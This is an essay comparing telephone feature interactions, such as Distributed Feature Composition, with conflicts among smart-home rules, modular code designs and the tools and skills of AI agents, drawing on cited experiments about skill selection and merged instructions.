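If features rarely conflicted, engineers would need less detection and rollback. In telephony, avoiding conflicts mostly meant designing an architecture that limits how features can affect each other. A well-documented attempt is Distributed Feature Composition (DFC), which Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave conceived in December 1996 and published in 1998, according to the project's web page, *Distributed Feature Composition*. The existing way of working was very slow. In *From Architecture to Requirements*, a talk from about 2003, Zave said that the developers of one large telephone switch produced one line of code per meeting.

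### One box for each feature

In DFC, each feature is a separate program called a box. Boxes connect through small internal calls, which carry signals in both directions and sound or video. When someone dials a number, a router builds a chain of boxes from one phone to the other. It chooses each box using the two addresses, the features each person subscribes to, an order of precedence among the features, and a record of the chain so far, which travels with the request.

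*Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service* (Bond, Cheung and colleagues) lists the rules for boxes. When a box has nothing to do, it passes signals along so that its presence can't be detected. When it does have a job, it must be able to do it without help. A box has no information about what is at the other end of its internal calls. Engineers can therefore add or remove a box without editing the others.

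Suppose Bob has voice mail and call forwarding on busy, and the order of precedence puts voice mail first. Carl calls while Bob is talking to Ann:

1. Carl's phone sends a request to reach Bob. Carl has no features, so the router looks up Bob's and connects the call to a voice mail box.
2. The voice mail box has nothing to do yet, so it passes the request on. The router connects it to a forwarding box, which also passes it on.
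3. Bob has no more features, so the router connects the call to his phone. The phone is in use, and a busy signal travels back along the chain.
4. The signal reaches the forwarding box first. Instead of passing it back, the box drops the connection to Bob's phone and requests the forwarding number.
5. If that number is free, it rings, and the voice mail box still has nothing to do. If it is busy too, the forwarding box passes the busy signal back and the voice mail box answers.

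If an engineer reverses the order, the voice mail box is next to Bob's phone, so it receives the busy signal first and answers the call. The forwarding box never receives a busy signal.

| Order of boxes, from Carl's phone to Bob's | Forwarding number is free | Forwarding number is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Voice mail, forwarding | Forwarding number rings | Voice mail answers |
| Forwarding, voice mail | Voice mail answers | Voice mail answers |

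The code in both boxes is the same in either order. The engineer changes the outcome by changing the order, as with Zave's priority rule for busy treatments. The second order makes forwarding useless for busy calls, so an engineer who knows what the two features do would choose the first.

Precedence can't settle every conflict. In the routing scheme that Zave describes, a request passes through the caller's features before those of the person called. In the earlier example of call screening, A's screening box therefore checks only B's number. B's forwarding box then sends out a request for C, the barred number. That request doesn't go back through A's screening box, so A still reaches C.

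### Where the order comes from

Choosing an order of precedence takes less work than filling in a feature manager's table, because a new feature needs only one position in the order. But whoever chooses that position still has to know how the new feature affects the others.

Zave's talk offers a principle for part of this choice. It sorts addresses by what they identify, such as a device, a person or a role, and ranks them by how abstract they are. A role is more abstract than the person who fills it, and a person is more abstract than the phone he is using. Features must then follow three constraints:

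- A feature acting for the person called does not change the caller's address.
- A feature acting for the caller may replace the caller's address only with a more abstract one.
- A feature acting for the person called may replace the address called only with a more concrete one.

Both features used by the doctor who calls patients from home satisfy these constraints. One replaces her home phone's address with the more abstract address of her medical role, and the other replaces the role's address with a phone's address when a patient returns the call.

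The constraints also help determine the order of the boxes. Features that belong to a device go nearest the phone, and those that belong to a role go further away. Engineers can place a feature by its kind of address without knowing which other features are present.

Giving people and phones separate addresses could also settle Zave's puzzle about Alice's forwarded calls. Alice would forward her calls to Bob's personal address if he is her secretary, but to the address of his desk phone if she is borrowing his office. The two cases would then have different settings, and Bob's own forwarding would apply only in the first.

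Even with these constraints, someone still has to rank features that belong to the same address, as Bob's voice mail and forwarding may both belong to his personal address. Some goals also conflict. A customer may want a second call to reach the same person, but a company may want to send each call to whichever employee is free. Zave accepts that real networks contain old features and addresses that break the constraints, and suggests enforcing the constraints in only part of a network if necessary.

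### What the designers built with it

Nearly all the evidence about DFC in use comes from its designers and their colleagues at AT&T. They began an internet version in 1999 and had it running within the year. For the first customer trial of CallVantage, AT&T's internet telephone service, they delivered eleven advanced features, including voice mail and ten-way calling, in two months. CallVantage served 100,000 customers and won two industry awards. The team later built AT&T's internal teleconferencing service, which handled millions of user-minutes each working day.

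Bond and colleagues report very few bugs in the feature code. Most maintenance problems came from connecting the service to other internet telephone equipment, which was still immature. By then 15 named features had their own boxes, and a typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes.

These results show that DFC could support a large commercial service. They are weaker evidence that the architecture made the work fast or the bugs rare. The designers call the speed apparently unprecedented, but they do not describe another team building the same features differently. They also reused features from earlier services, so the two months do not cover all of the development work. Even with DFC, they still had to analyse feature interactions while designing the service.

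The chain of boxes reduced performance, a problem the team struggled with throughout the project. Bond and colleagues say that performance eventually became comparable to that of other systems. They also admit that the industry, including AT&T, saw DFC as "a radical and unpopular technology" because it put modularity ahead of performance and existing standards.

The SIP Servlet standard, a set of rules for writing internet telephone applications in Java, later moved towards DFC. *An Application Router for SIP Servlet Application Composition* (Cheung and Purdy, 2008) explains that version 1.1 standardises how several applications combine to handle one call, with a router at the centre. The project page says the standard incorporates DFC. This adoption suggests that DFC was useful outside the original project, but doesn't show how many conflicts it prevented.

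### Missed events and other objections

Hay and Atlee object that a chain makes features react to an event one at a time, so some features may miss events they need. Suppose Bob adds a feature that lists everyone who called while his line was busy. If its box is on the caller's side of voice mail, voice mail reacts to the busy signal first and the list stays empty. Moving the box next to Bob's phone fixes this if the box records the busy signal and then passes it on.

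DFC uses the same effect on purpose, because forwarding can take precedence over voice mail only if voice mail does not receive the first busy signal. But each feature's designer has to decide which signals to stop, and Hay and Atlee point out that a later feature may make those decisions wrong.

In their alternative, several features can react to the same event at once. A composition rule allows compatible reactions and uses priorities to choose between conflicting ones. A stricter version also blocks any action that would violate a condition set by a feature. For example, the feature for 911 emergency calls can set the condition that a call must not be put on hold. Call waiting and three-way calling use different kinds of hold, but the condition covers both because both are classified as holds. It would also cover any new kind that an engineer classified as a hold.

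This lets features share events more freely and can protect conditions that a chain cannot. But people still have to rank the features and write down the conditions.

DFC also relies on the structure of a telephone call, in which a path of signals connects the caller and the person called. Zave's advice in the talk is to "be domain-specific", and she made most of her progress after she stopped trying to accommodate every old system.

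Some other programs have a similar path, such as the one in the payroll website from the central filter to the export function. DFC's rules would have forbidden agent A from removing the function's own permission check, because each box has to do its job without relying on another box. The price cache fits the pattern less well, because it conflicts with the bulk update through a shared database, and a bulk update does not have to pass through the code that looks up prices.

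Even within telephony, the choice of framework can change how engineers divide up a service. *Experience with modularity in an advanced teleconferencing service deployment* (Cheung and Smith, 2009) describes designing one service under an early version of DFC and under the SIP Servlet framework. Both designs aimed at modularity but turned out very different, which Cheung and Smith attribute partly to the frameworks and partly to how settled the requirements were at the time. The comparison suggests that there is no single natural way to divide a service into modules, though it can't isolate the effect of the framework because the requirements changed too.

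### Should features be the units at all?

Bredereke's *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?* questions whether a system should be organised by feature. This approach is attractive because engineers can make any change by adding a new description, without altering the old ones. The descriptions explain each feature clearly, but the interactions stay hidden in the composition rule. Zave concedes this in her talk, and presents DFC as a way to manage the hidden interactions.

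In one of Bredereke's examples, a rule of the architecture itself causes a conflict. A pizza chain has a single phone number, and the network looks up the caller's area to find the nearest branch. Call screening also uses a lookup, to fetch the caller's list of barred numbers. To prevent endless loops, a switch may allow only one lookup per call. Screening uses up that lookup, so the subscriber can't order a pizza. Allowing a second lookup would help until someone added a third feature that needed one.

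Replacing a system's architecture doesn't remove all such conflicts. TINA was an ambitious plan to replace the existing design of telephone services. Kolberg and Magill checked it against the field's benchmark of interactions, and Bredereke reports that several were still possible, including forwarding loops and the conflict between showing and hiding a caller's number. The causes were broken assumptions and people's conflicting goals. An architecture can make assumptions easier to find, but callers and the people they call may still want different things.

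Bredereke prefers to organise software around the decisions that are likely to change. Each module hides one such decision from the others, and its interface consists of the assumptions that other modules may rely on. For example, several telephone features each assume sole control of the twelve buttons and the hook. Bredereke would make one part of the system responsible for the user's controls, so that two features could not give the same key different meanings. He also wants layers, in which some features provide a common base for others, and notes that DFC has none.

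In a case study, he wrote requirements for a telephone system that distinguished devices, people and users' roles. Screening could then block either a device or a role, and forwarding had two corresponding kinds, which removed the conflict between them. His solution is close to Zave's, although they disagree about whether features should be the main units.

Some features in the case study still conflicted. Bredereke's software warned that two screening features removed the same section of the requirements. He inspected the two features by hand, found a contradiction, and added another feature to resolve it. He also acknowledges that old systems are hard to restructure and that future changes are hard to predict.

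### Independent concepts and explicit rules

*What You See Is What It Does* (Meng and Jackson, 2025) proposes a similar structure for code written by language models. (This is Daniel Jackson of MIT, not the Michael Jackson who helped to design DFC.) The paper divides a program into "concepts", independent services that each have one purpose, such as managing passwords or comments. Concepts may not call each other or read each other's data. Rules called synchronisations connect them, in the form "when these actions happen, and these conditions hold, do this".

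For example, one rule might delete a post when a moderator rejects it, and another might delete a post's comments whenever the post is deleted. The second rule works whether the author or a moderator caused the deletion, so a programmer doesn't have to remember to delete the comments in the code for each case.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Beyond Objects* that the usual alternative, object-oriented programming, is a cause of tangled code. It assigns each piece of behaviour to an object that represents something in the world, such as a user or a restaurant. A reservation involves both, so the programmer has to choose arbitrarily where to put its code. Jackson predicts that language models will copy such habits and produce large amounts of fragile code, but does not measure this.

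Synchronisations might prevent the stale price in the price cache example. Suppose a program has a Price concept with an action called "set". Agent A adds a Cache concept and a rule that deletes an item's cached copy whenever "set" changes its price. Agent B writes the bulk update without knowing about the cache. If the update uses "set" for each item, A's rule runs each time, and the stale price never appears. But if B adds a faster action, "set many", A's rule doesn't apply to it and the bug returns.

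Meng and Jackson tried their design on Conduit, a small blogging application with over 100 existing implementations. They wrote one version by hand and checked that it passed the standard tests. They then had a language model generate a second version, giving it only the relevant material for each concept. Almost every attempt worked the first time.

The synchronisations, which are the rules for combining concepts, took more attempts. Tests showed that some were missing, including one to check that a person deleting a comment had written it. Meng and Jackson found that omission with their own tests, because the standard tests did not cover the requirement. Keeping the concepts separate had made them easy to generate, but the synchronisations still needed checking.

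One bug came from the order of the rules:

1. A new user registers with a password that does not meet the requirements.
2. One rule creates the user's account.
3. Another rule tries to set the password, which fails.
4. The user tries again with a better password, but the system replies that the username already exists.

The user concept and the password concept both worked as specified. The system records which rule caused each action, so the researchers could find the rules involved and give them to a language model. The model correctly proposed checking the password before creating the account. The repair added two rules, changed one, and left the concepts unchanged.

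This interaction is easy to trace, but the design did not prevent it. Meng and Jackson also found that dividing behaviour into so many small rules made it harder to understand a whole sequence at a glance. They looked at a few conventional versions of Conduit and found code that crossed the intended boundaries between modules, but they had not yet made a systematic comparison.

### Programs that can block each other's actions

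In behavioural programming, separate pieces of a program can block each other's actions. *Context-Oriented Behavioral Programming* (2020) describes the basic method. Each piece, called a behavioural thread, specifies which events it requests, which it waits for and which it blocks. At each step, the system chooses an event that at least one thread has requested and no thread has blocked. The threads that requested or were waiting for that event then continue, and the others stay paused.

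This method could stop the forwarded call that got past A's screening. The forwarding thread would request a connection from A to C, and the screening thread would block any connection from A to C, whichever feature requested it. The screening thread could be written without any reference to forwarding. A's wish would prevail over B's because a block overrides a request. But the method requires both threads to use the same events and run under one coordinator, which rival telephone companies would have had to agree to share.

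In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, Berzack and Katz (2025) used GPT-4 and later Claude to write a scenario-based program that plays Connect4, a game in which players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. A person described each rule or strategy, the model wrote a separate thread for it, and the person reviewed the result. One thread, for example, blocks moves in full columns.

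The strategies soon conflicted. One might block a move because it could help the opponent later, even though the same move would win the game immediately. No other thread could override the block, so the program would not make the winning move.

Berzack and Katz solved this by giving priorities to individual requests and blocks, an idea that the language model had suggested. If r is the highest priority with which any thread requests an event, and b is the highest with which any thread blocks it, the event can happen only if

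r > b

The system chooses an event with the highest r among those that pass this test. Winning moves have a priority of 20,000. If a cautious strategy used a block with a priority of 15,000 against a winning move, the program would now make the move and win. Rules that must never be overridden, such as the one about full columns, can block with infinite priority.

The program won every match against three other Connect4 programs, including ten against one of them. A model checker also proved that it would win from six fixed openings, whatever the opponent did next. The whole game had too many states to check, and Berzack and Katz say the program can still lose.

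As in DFC and in Hay and Atlee's design, someone had to set priorities. A programmer can write a thread without reading the others, but choosing a priority between 15,000 and 20,000 requires some idea of what the other priorities are for.

### Do these designs reduce agents' errors?

None of these experiments measures whether agents make fewer errors with concepts or behavioural threads than with ordinary code. Meng and Jackson report that their method worked on one application, and Berzack and Katz report that theirs worked on one game. Neither pair gave the same model the same job without its method.

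The closest measurements concern modular code in general. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, compared single agents with agents that could delegate work to sub-agents. The agents built whole programs, which the researchers scored with hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

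They also let agents continue for up to 20 hours of working time on three hard tasks. The teams wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions. On a program that displays differences between files, the single agent put nearly all its code in one file, and the team scored clearly higher for the same cost. Where the single agent had divided its code into modules, the gap was small or the single agent did better.

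This fits the idea that modular code helps agents, but Lyu and colleagues only observed the difference in structure and did not test its effect separately. Sub-agents also start with an empty conversation, which helped in other runs and may have contributed here. Modularity sometimes did harm, because code could break where modules depended on each other.

A direct test could use two versions of Conduit, one conventional and one built from concepts. Agents would make the same pairs of changes to each version, and researchers would compare how often both changes worked together, using new tests for the combined behaviour. The agents would have to write any synchronisations themselves, because leaving those to a person would hide much of the difficulty.

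Such a test would also have to allow for how familiar models already are with the new structure. Berzack and Katz found that their models invented functions that did not exist, partly because examples of behavioural programming are scarce. Meng and Jackson suspect that models trained on object-oriented code don't yet make full use of concepts. Agents might do badly with the new structure at first because they lack practice, so researchers would need to give them good examples before judging the design.

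## Do the tools and instructions given to an agent interact in the same way?

Feature interactions can also arise among the parts of a single agent. An agent combines a language model with tools, written instructions and stored notes, often from several suppliers, and its user may be the first person to run that combination. Like telephone features, these parts share resources and can trigger each other. But telephone exchanges combined features by running code, whereas an agent's written instructions take effect only through how the model interprets them.

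Researchers were looking for feature interactions outside telephony long before such agents existed. *'Feature' Interactions Outside a Telecom Domain* (Blair, Blair and colleagues, 2001) describes a mobile device with separate managers for power and network use. When the battery runs low, the power manager asks applications to stop using the network so that the network hardware can sleep. The network manager then detects unused capacity and tells the applications they can use it.

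### Smart-home rules

Smart homes brought the problem to people who were not programmers. On the service IFTTT, short for "if this then that", users write rules called recipes, each of which performs an action when a trigger occurs. Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017), in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, define two ways in which recipe A can set off recipe B:

- **Directly:** A's action is B's trigger. For example, one recipe saves any Facebook photo in which someone has tagged the user to a phone album, and another posts every new photo in that album publicly on Flickr.
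- **Through the room:** A's action changes something physical that B's trigger measures. If one recipe switches off a fan, the room may warm up enough for another recipe to open a window.

Surbatovich and colleagues had 19,323 different public recipes but no record of which ones people used together, so they simulated users by drawing sets of recipes. A set of 30 contained between one and two chains on average, nearly all of them two recipes long. More than half the chains included a recipe that could leak private information or give outsiders some control, but so would about three-quarters of randomly chosen pairs, because half of all the recipes had this weakness individually. A follow-up, *How Risky are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed and found far fewer realistic risks than the earlier work had suggested.

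Even so, harmless rules can be dangerous together. *IoTGuard* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) gives the example of an app that opens a water valve to supply the fire sprinklers and another that closes the valve when it detects a leak. If water from the sprinklers reaches the leak sensor, the second app cuts off the water during the fire.

Another of their examples involves three apps:

1. The owner is away, and an app turns on the living-room light to make the house look occupied.
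2. A second app treats the light as a sign that someone has come home and switches the house to "home" mode.
3. A third app responds to "home" mode by turning on the heater and unlocking the patio door.

IoTGuard works much like a telephone feature manager. It adds code to each app so that the app reports what it is about to do and waits for permission. A server combines these reports into a model of how the apps affect each other and blocks any action that would break a policy, such as one requiring the doors to be locked when nobody is home. IoTGuard caught all 12 policy violations in a set of 20 deliberately flawed apps. In a simulated home with 65 apps from public marketplaces, it blocked 16 unsafe states involving 11 of the apps. The checks increased running time by 17.3% for a single app and 19.8% for five interacting apps.

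Someone still has to write the policies and decide, for example, that putting out a fire matters more than stopping a leak. IoTGuard follows connections only through devices and modes, so it could miss one that runs through room temperature. Ding, Hu and Cheng later designed IoTSafe to cover physical interactions as well.

### The parts of an agent and where they meet

An agent toolchain is the model, tools, skills, memory and instructions that make up a working agent. As Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, a tool gives the agent one capability, such as searching the web or running code. A skill is a written procedure for when to use such capabilities, in what order, and how to check the results. Skills usually come as a folder with a main text file, which the agent opens if the skill's name and description seem relevant. One public site offered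 more than 700,000 skills.

Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an agent find and use tools from different suppliers. MCP does not determine how to combine the tools, so the model has to work that out during each task. The parts of a toolchain can affect each other in several places:

- **The context**, which is the text the model reads at each step. It contains the user's request, the instructions, descriptions of the tools and skills, and the results of earlier steps. Its length is limited, and any part of it can change how the model interprets the rest.
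- **Files and accounts.** Two tools may edit the same folder or use the same email account, and one skill may leave a file where another expects none.
- **The model's choice.** Several tools or skills may suit the same step, and the presence of one can stop the model from choosing another.

People can also design tools or skills to sabotage others, but accidental clashes need no attacker.

### Tools from different suppliers

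Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) describes how tools that are reasonable individually can make an agent less effective together. Suppose an agent can reach the code-hosting site GitHub through a web browser, a command-line terminal and a dedicated MCP tool. Any of the three might be enough alone. But if the agent switches to another branch (line of development) in the browser, the terminal stays on the old one. The agent could then run its tests in the terminal and draw conclusions about the wrong code.

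Microsoft's researchers also launched and inspected 1,470 MCP servers, the programs that supply tools. They found 775 tools whose names clashed with others, including tools called "search" on 32 servers. A model given two tools with the same name cannot specify which one to call. Some agent software stops with an error, while Claude Code avoids the problem by adding a unique prefix to each name. The prefix identifies the tool, but the model still has to decide which kind of search to use.

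Tools can also interfere with each other by filling the context. Half of the tools that the researchers managed to test returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned an average of 557,766, more than the 400,000 that fit in GPT-5's context. After calling such a tool, an agent might have no room for the results of any other.

These figures show how easily interference could happen, but they don't measure how often it does, because two servers with a "search" tool can clash only if someone connects both to the same agent. Reports of actual clashes are scattered. In *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (2026), one participant says that as a company adds more tools, results conflict more often and the system becomes less stable. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) has a category for wrong assumptions about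 files, folders and workspaces, some of which caused conflicts. That category contains only five issues, compared with 133 in the broader category of server and tool configuration.

Giving an agent more tools may not help, even when they all come from one designer. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) tested combinations of simpler and more advanced tools for finding the cause of a fault in a computer system. With the model Qwen3.7-Plus, a combination rarely located faults better than the strongest kind of tool in it did alone.

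### Choosing among many skills

Skills that an agent never opens can still affect it, because their names and descriptions are in the context. In January 2026, Li, in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how accurately two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, picked the right skill from libraries of 5 to 200. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% with 200. Li fitted the results with a curve of the form

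accuracy = α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

where n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the number of skills at which accuracy has halved, and γ controls how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, α was about 0.97, κ was 91.8 and γ was 1.72. Li compares the decline to a phase transition, a sudden change like water freezing, but these values give a fairly gradual fall, from 90% at 20 skills to 72% at 50, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200.

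Similarity between skills caused much of the loss in accuracy. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li kept the total at 20 but paired each skill with a similar one, such as calculating a sum and calculating an average, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Li used artificial skills and only asked the models to name one, so the experiment did not test how agents behave during real work.

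Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, using 82 tasks for which the right skills were always installed. They added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills and ran three open-weight models three times on each task. The agents loaded 73.6% of the skills they needed when there were no irrelevant skills, but only 27.4% when there were 1,000. They seldom loaded a wrong skill, but in about half the runs with 1,000 irrelevant skills they loaded none.

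When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to choose skills, without doing the task, the models still found 73.9% of the right ones among the 1,000 irrelevant ones. On ten of the tasks, the researchers replaced the irrelevant names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of needed skills that the models loaded rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, which suggests that the amount of extra text was not the main obstacle. Hiding only the descriptions raised the share almost as much.

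This is a feature interaction by Au and Atlee's definition, since a skill that would have guided the agent has no effect when other skills are present. Distributed Feature Composition avoided the problem in telephony by making idle features undetectable. A separate selection step has a similar effect for skills, because the agent doing the task then sees only a short list. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, the model GLM-5 solved 42.7% of tasks at least once in three runs without this step and 58.5% with it. But the selection step can leave out a skill that the agent later needs.

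### Failures caused by a single skill

A skill can do harm on its own. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (August 2026), Dong, Gao and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills and with none. They found 125 cases in which a run with a particular skill failed, while a run with no skill or with a similar skill succeeded. In another 182 cases the task succeeded, but the skill made the run much less efficient, often because the agent ran far more checks than it needed.

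Only two of the 125 failures came from skills that plainly did not apply to the task. In 86, a relevant skill led the agent to get part of the task wrong, leave part of it out, or run out of time. One task required net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent calculated the ratio but did not multiply it by 100, while the comparison run did. In another task, the skill's example showed how to make several settings adjustable, but not the choice of language model. The agent followed the example and left out that setting, although the task required it.

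These are poor matches between one skill and one task, so they do not show how often two good skills clash. The count is also harder to interpret because in 87 of the 125 failures, the successful run used a different skill rather than no skill. In those cases, the agent might have failed without any skill too.

Some failures do resemble feature interactions because they involve a shared environment. In one, the agent found that the project's copy of a spreadsheet library was too old, installed a newer copy elsewhere and tested its work with the newer copy. The grading software used the project's copy, so the work failed. Dong and colleagues attribute 13 failures to mismatched environments.

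### Two sound instructions that clash at one step

In this invented example, an agent has two skills by different authors. The skill for database changes includes the instruction "Save a backup in the project folder first, and restore it if the final check fails." The skill for tidy patches includes "Once the tests pass, delete all files that are not under version control." The agent uses both while changing how a shop stores its customer accounts:

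1. It saves a backup in the project folder.
2. It changes the database, and the tests pass.
3. It deletes the files that are not under version control, including the backup.
4. The final check finds that some accounts are missing.
5. The agent tries to restore the backup, but the file no longer exists.

Each instruction is sensible, and neither contradicts the other as written. They conflict only at step 3, which does harm only if the final check then fails. Most trial runs would end well, so an author who tested the two skills together could easily miss the problem. The solution is to add a condition to the tidying instruction, so that the agent keeps the backup until the final check has passed.

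### Reconciling skills in advance

*SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for clashes before an agent starts work and writes a single merged skill. It distinguishes three types of interaction. In a hard conflict, two instructions require incompatible actions at the same point. In a soft conflict, they favour competing goals, such as short code and extensive comments. Redundant instructions repeat each other and give the model more to read.

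SkillFusion uses a language model for most of the work:

1. It breaks each skill into short constraints. Each one has a type, such as a rule about tools or style, and a scope, which specifies when it applies.
2. It selects pairs of constraints that have the same type and overlapping scopes, along with some doubtful pairs.
3. It classifies each selected pair and takes a second, more sceptical look at the uncertain ones.
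4. For a hard conflict, it specifies when each constraint applies or which has priority. For a soft conflict, it looks for wording that satisfies both. For redundancy, it keeps the more specific version.

For example, one public spreadsheet skill recommends openpyxl, an add-on library for Python, while another requires the agent to use only what comes with Python. The merged skill can keep both instructions because the first applies to editing formulas and formatting, and the second applies to auditing a workbook's structure. Without those scopes, the instructions seem contradictory.

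The selection in step 2 is a filter like those used in telephony, and it can discard real conflicts. People labelled 300 pairs of constraints and found 60 incompatible. SkillFusion missed 24 of these when it filtered strictly on type and scope, and 10 when it also included the doubtful pairs. The strict filter might well discard the backup example, because one instruction applies before the database change and the other after the tests.

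Huang and colleagues measured the effect of each type of interaction on short programming tasks, using skills they had constructed for the purpose:

| Instructions given to the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One skill | 82.3% |
| Skills with soft conflicts | 77.6% |
| Skills with redundant instructions | 75.8% |
| Skills with hard conflicts | 71.6% |
| Skills with all three | 63.1% |

The damage grew as the number of constraints increased. With four constructed skills containing 20 constraints in total, the agent solved 70.6% of tasks using the original text and 82.5% using SkillFusion's version. With 140 constraints, the figures were 27.9% and 70.8%.

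SkillFusion was also tested on three groups of five public skills. For spreadsheet tasks, joining the five texts together gave worse results than using no skill. SkillFusion solved 48.8% of these tasks, 4.8 percentage points more than a method in which a model rewrote, criticised and revised the combined text. It beat that method by about four points on tasks involving websites and real software projects. On the software projects, however, picking the best single skill for each task with hindsight would have worked better than SkillFusion.

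Flat contradictions were rare in the public skills. Among 2,580 pairs of constraints that passed the filter, SkillFusion identified 7 hard conflicts, 239 soft conflicts and 37 redundant pairs. The experiment with 140 constraints therefore shows how bad interactions can get in a crowded set of instructions, but it does not represent a typical choice of five skills.

### When a model's reading is the composition rule

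In a toolchain, much of the composition rule (the plus sign in Zave's formula) is the model's interpretation of the text in its context. *Formal Skill* (2026) explains why this is a weak form of control. A skill can include an instruction never to edit the tests, and the model may follow it, but the software running the agent cannot block such an edit unless someone also writes the restriction in code.

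*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) makes a related point about teams of agents. Coordination was a known problem decades before language models, but agents now often coordinate through roles described in ordinary language and conventions that nobody has formally verified.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model with the same skills and request may act differently on two runs. The backup example could go in several ways:

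| How the model interprets the tidying instruction | What happens when the final check fails |
|---|---|
| "All files" includes the backup | The agent cannot restore the accounts |
| The backup does not count because the agent may still need it | The agent restores the accounts |
| Tidying should wait until all the checks are over | The agent restores the accounts |

The toolchain doesn't change between these runs, so a test that passes once shows only that the combination can work. If the model takes the first interpretation in one run out of ten, ten trial runs have a 35% chance of missing it. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and each run must include a failed final check for the harm to appear.

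Some common measures hide this variation. Liu and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. An agent that succeeds on a task half the time has an 87.5% chance of meeting that standard, but its user would see about half of its attempts fail.

A model's ability to interpret instructions can also help. A telephone feature could not work out what a subscriber wanted, but a model may realise that deleting the backup would be foolish. Strong models can also manage without a skill they have failed to load. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded 30.9% of the skills it needed instead of 81.3%, but the share of tasks it solved fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. However, the same ability to interpret makes interactions harder to notice. Huang and colleagues cite research in which even strong models often followed conflicting instructions only in part, without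 mentioning the conflict.

Changing the model also changes the composition rule, even if every skill stays the same. Huang and colleagues gave identical merged texts to three models and found that texts produced by free rewriting worked less consistently than SkillFusion's. MiniMax-M2.5 solved 9.8% of the website tasks with the rewritten skill and 23.6% with SkillFusion's version. A company that updates its agent's model would therefore need to retest its combinations of skills.

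Developers can enforce the most important rules in software instead of relying on the model to follow them. In the backup example, the software that runs the agent could block deletion of the backup until the final check has passed, much as IoTGuard blocks an app from unlocking a door. This would work however the model interpreted the instructions, but someone would have to foresee the clash to write the rule.

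## Where does the comparison with telephony hold, and where does it fail?

In their review of feature interaction research in telephony, Calder and colleagues gave a mixed answer to whether the field had made significant advances. They wrote that the pessimistic answer was "we have failed thus far," but thought this incomplete because researchers now understood the problem much better. They found little proof of practical success, however. Of the 18 software engineering techniques they list, researchers had tried only four on an industrial scale. Few run-time systems were in operation, and most experiments used interactions that the researchers already knew about.

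Phone companies may have had more success than they published. They had good reason to keep their methods private because they were competing for customers, and Calder and colleagues assume some of the research reached the companies. Exchanges with hundreds of features kept working, so the companies had some way to cope, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they used the researchers' methods or a lot of manual work.

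The researchers' explanations of why features clash should therefore be more useful to people working with AI agents than any particular telephone method. Whether a method carries over depends on how closely the new conditions resemble those in telephony, and the resemblance is different for a shared code base than for an agent's toolchain.

| | Telephone features | Patches to a shared code base | Parts of an agent toolchain |
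|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Rival companies kept their code secret | Agents can read existing code, but often not patches in progress | Skills are readable, but suppliers may hide a tool's code |
| Form of change | Optional additions | Edits to the base system | Mostly optional additions |
| Pace | Months or years | Minutes or hours | Moments to install |
| Intent | Subscribers' reasons usually unrecorded | Written requests, often visible to only one agent | The user's request, plus instructions from several suppliers |
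| Authorship | Different teams and companies | Often one model | Many suppliers, but one model interprets the instructions |

### Access to information

Calder and colleagues expected most known methods, including checks before release, to work when one company supplied all the services. When rival companies supplied them, only run-time methods that needed little information were practical. Calder and colleagues doubted that rivals would check their products against each other's in advance unless a regulator intervened.

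A shared code base is closer to the single-company case, because an agent can read any function that matters to its task, while a telephone company couldn't read a competitor's features. But pairs of agents in the ParallACT benchmark often failed even though they could read the whole repository, because they didn't have each other's requests and unfinished patches. Disclosure of existing code would have helped telephone engineers, but a coding agent may need code that nobody has written yet. It then needs either a description of the other change or a chance to start after that change is finished.

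A toolchain can be more like the case of rival companies, because a supplier can offer a tool through the Model Context Protocol without revealing how it works. Skills are text, so people can compare them in advance. Calder and colleagues warned that standardising the format of messages between services does not prevent interactions. Engineers also need a specification of what the services do, which is much harder to write. In the earlier GitHub example, the browser and the terminal can both work correctly while showing the agent different branches of the code.

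### Optional features and permanent patches

A subscriber could switch off a telephone feature and still make ordinary calls, but a patch changes the base system itself. Once a project merges the price cache, later agents read it as ordinary code, and other patches may depend on it.

Old interactions are harder to diagnose between patches than between telephone features. An engineer who suspects call waiting can switch it off and repeat the call, but removing a patch from six months ago may break the code built on it since. Version control helps with recent changes because it keeps the old code, so a tool can rebuild the base version with each patch alone. Telephone companies seldom had such a complete record of a competitor's feature.

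Toolchains resemble telephony more closely here, because users can add and remove skills much as subscribers could switch features on and off. Users also create combinations that no supplier has tried. The 700,000 skills on one public site form about 245 billion pairs. But removing a skill is a less reliable way to test whether it caused a problem than switching off a telephone feature, because the model may act differently on the next run even if the skills stay the same.

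### Years against minutes

Griffeth counted 37 interactions among eight telephone features. If a person needed ten minutes to settle each one, the work would take about six hours. That is little compared with the time it took to develop the features, but agents could write eight patches in less than six hours. Requiring a human decision about every interaction could therefore work in telephony but delay a team of agents.

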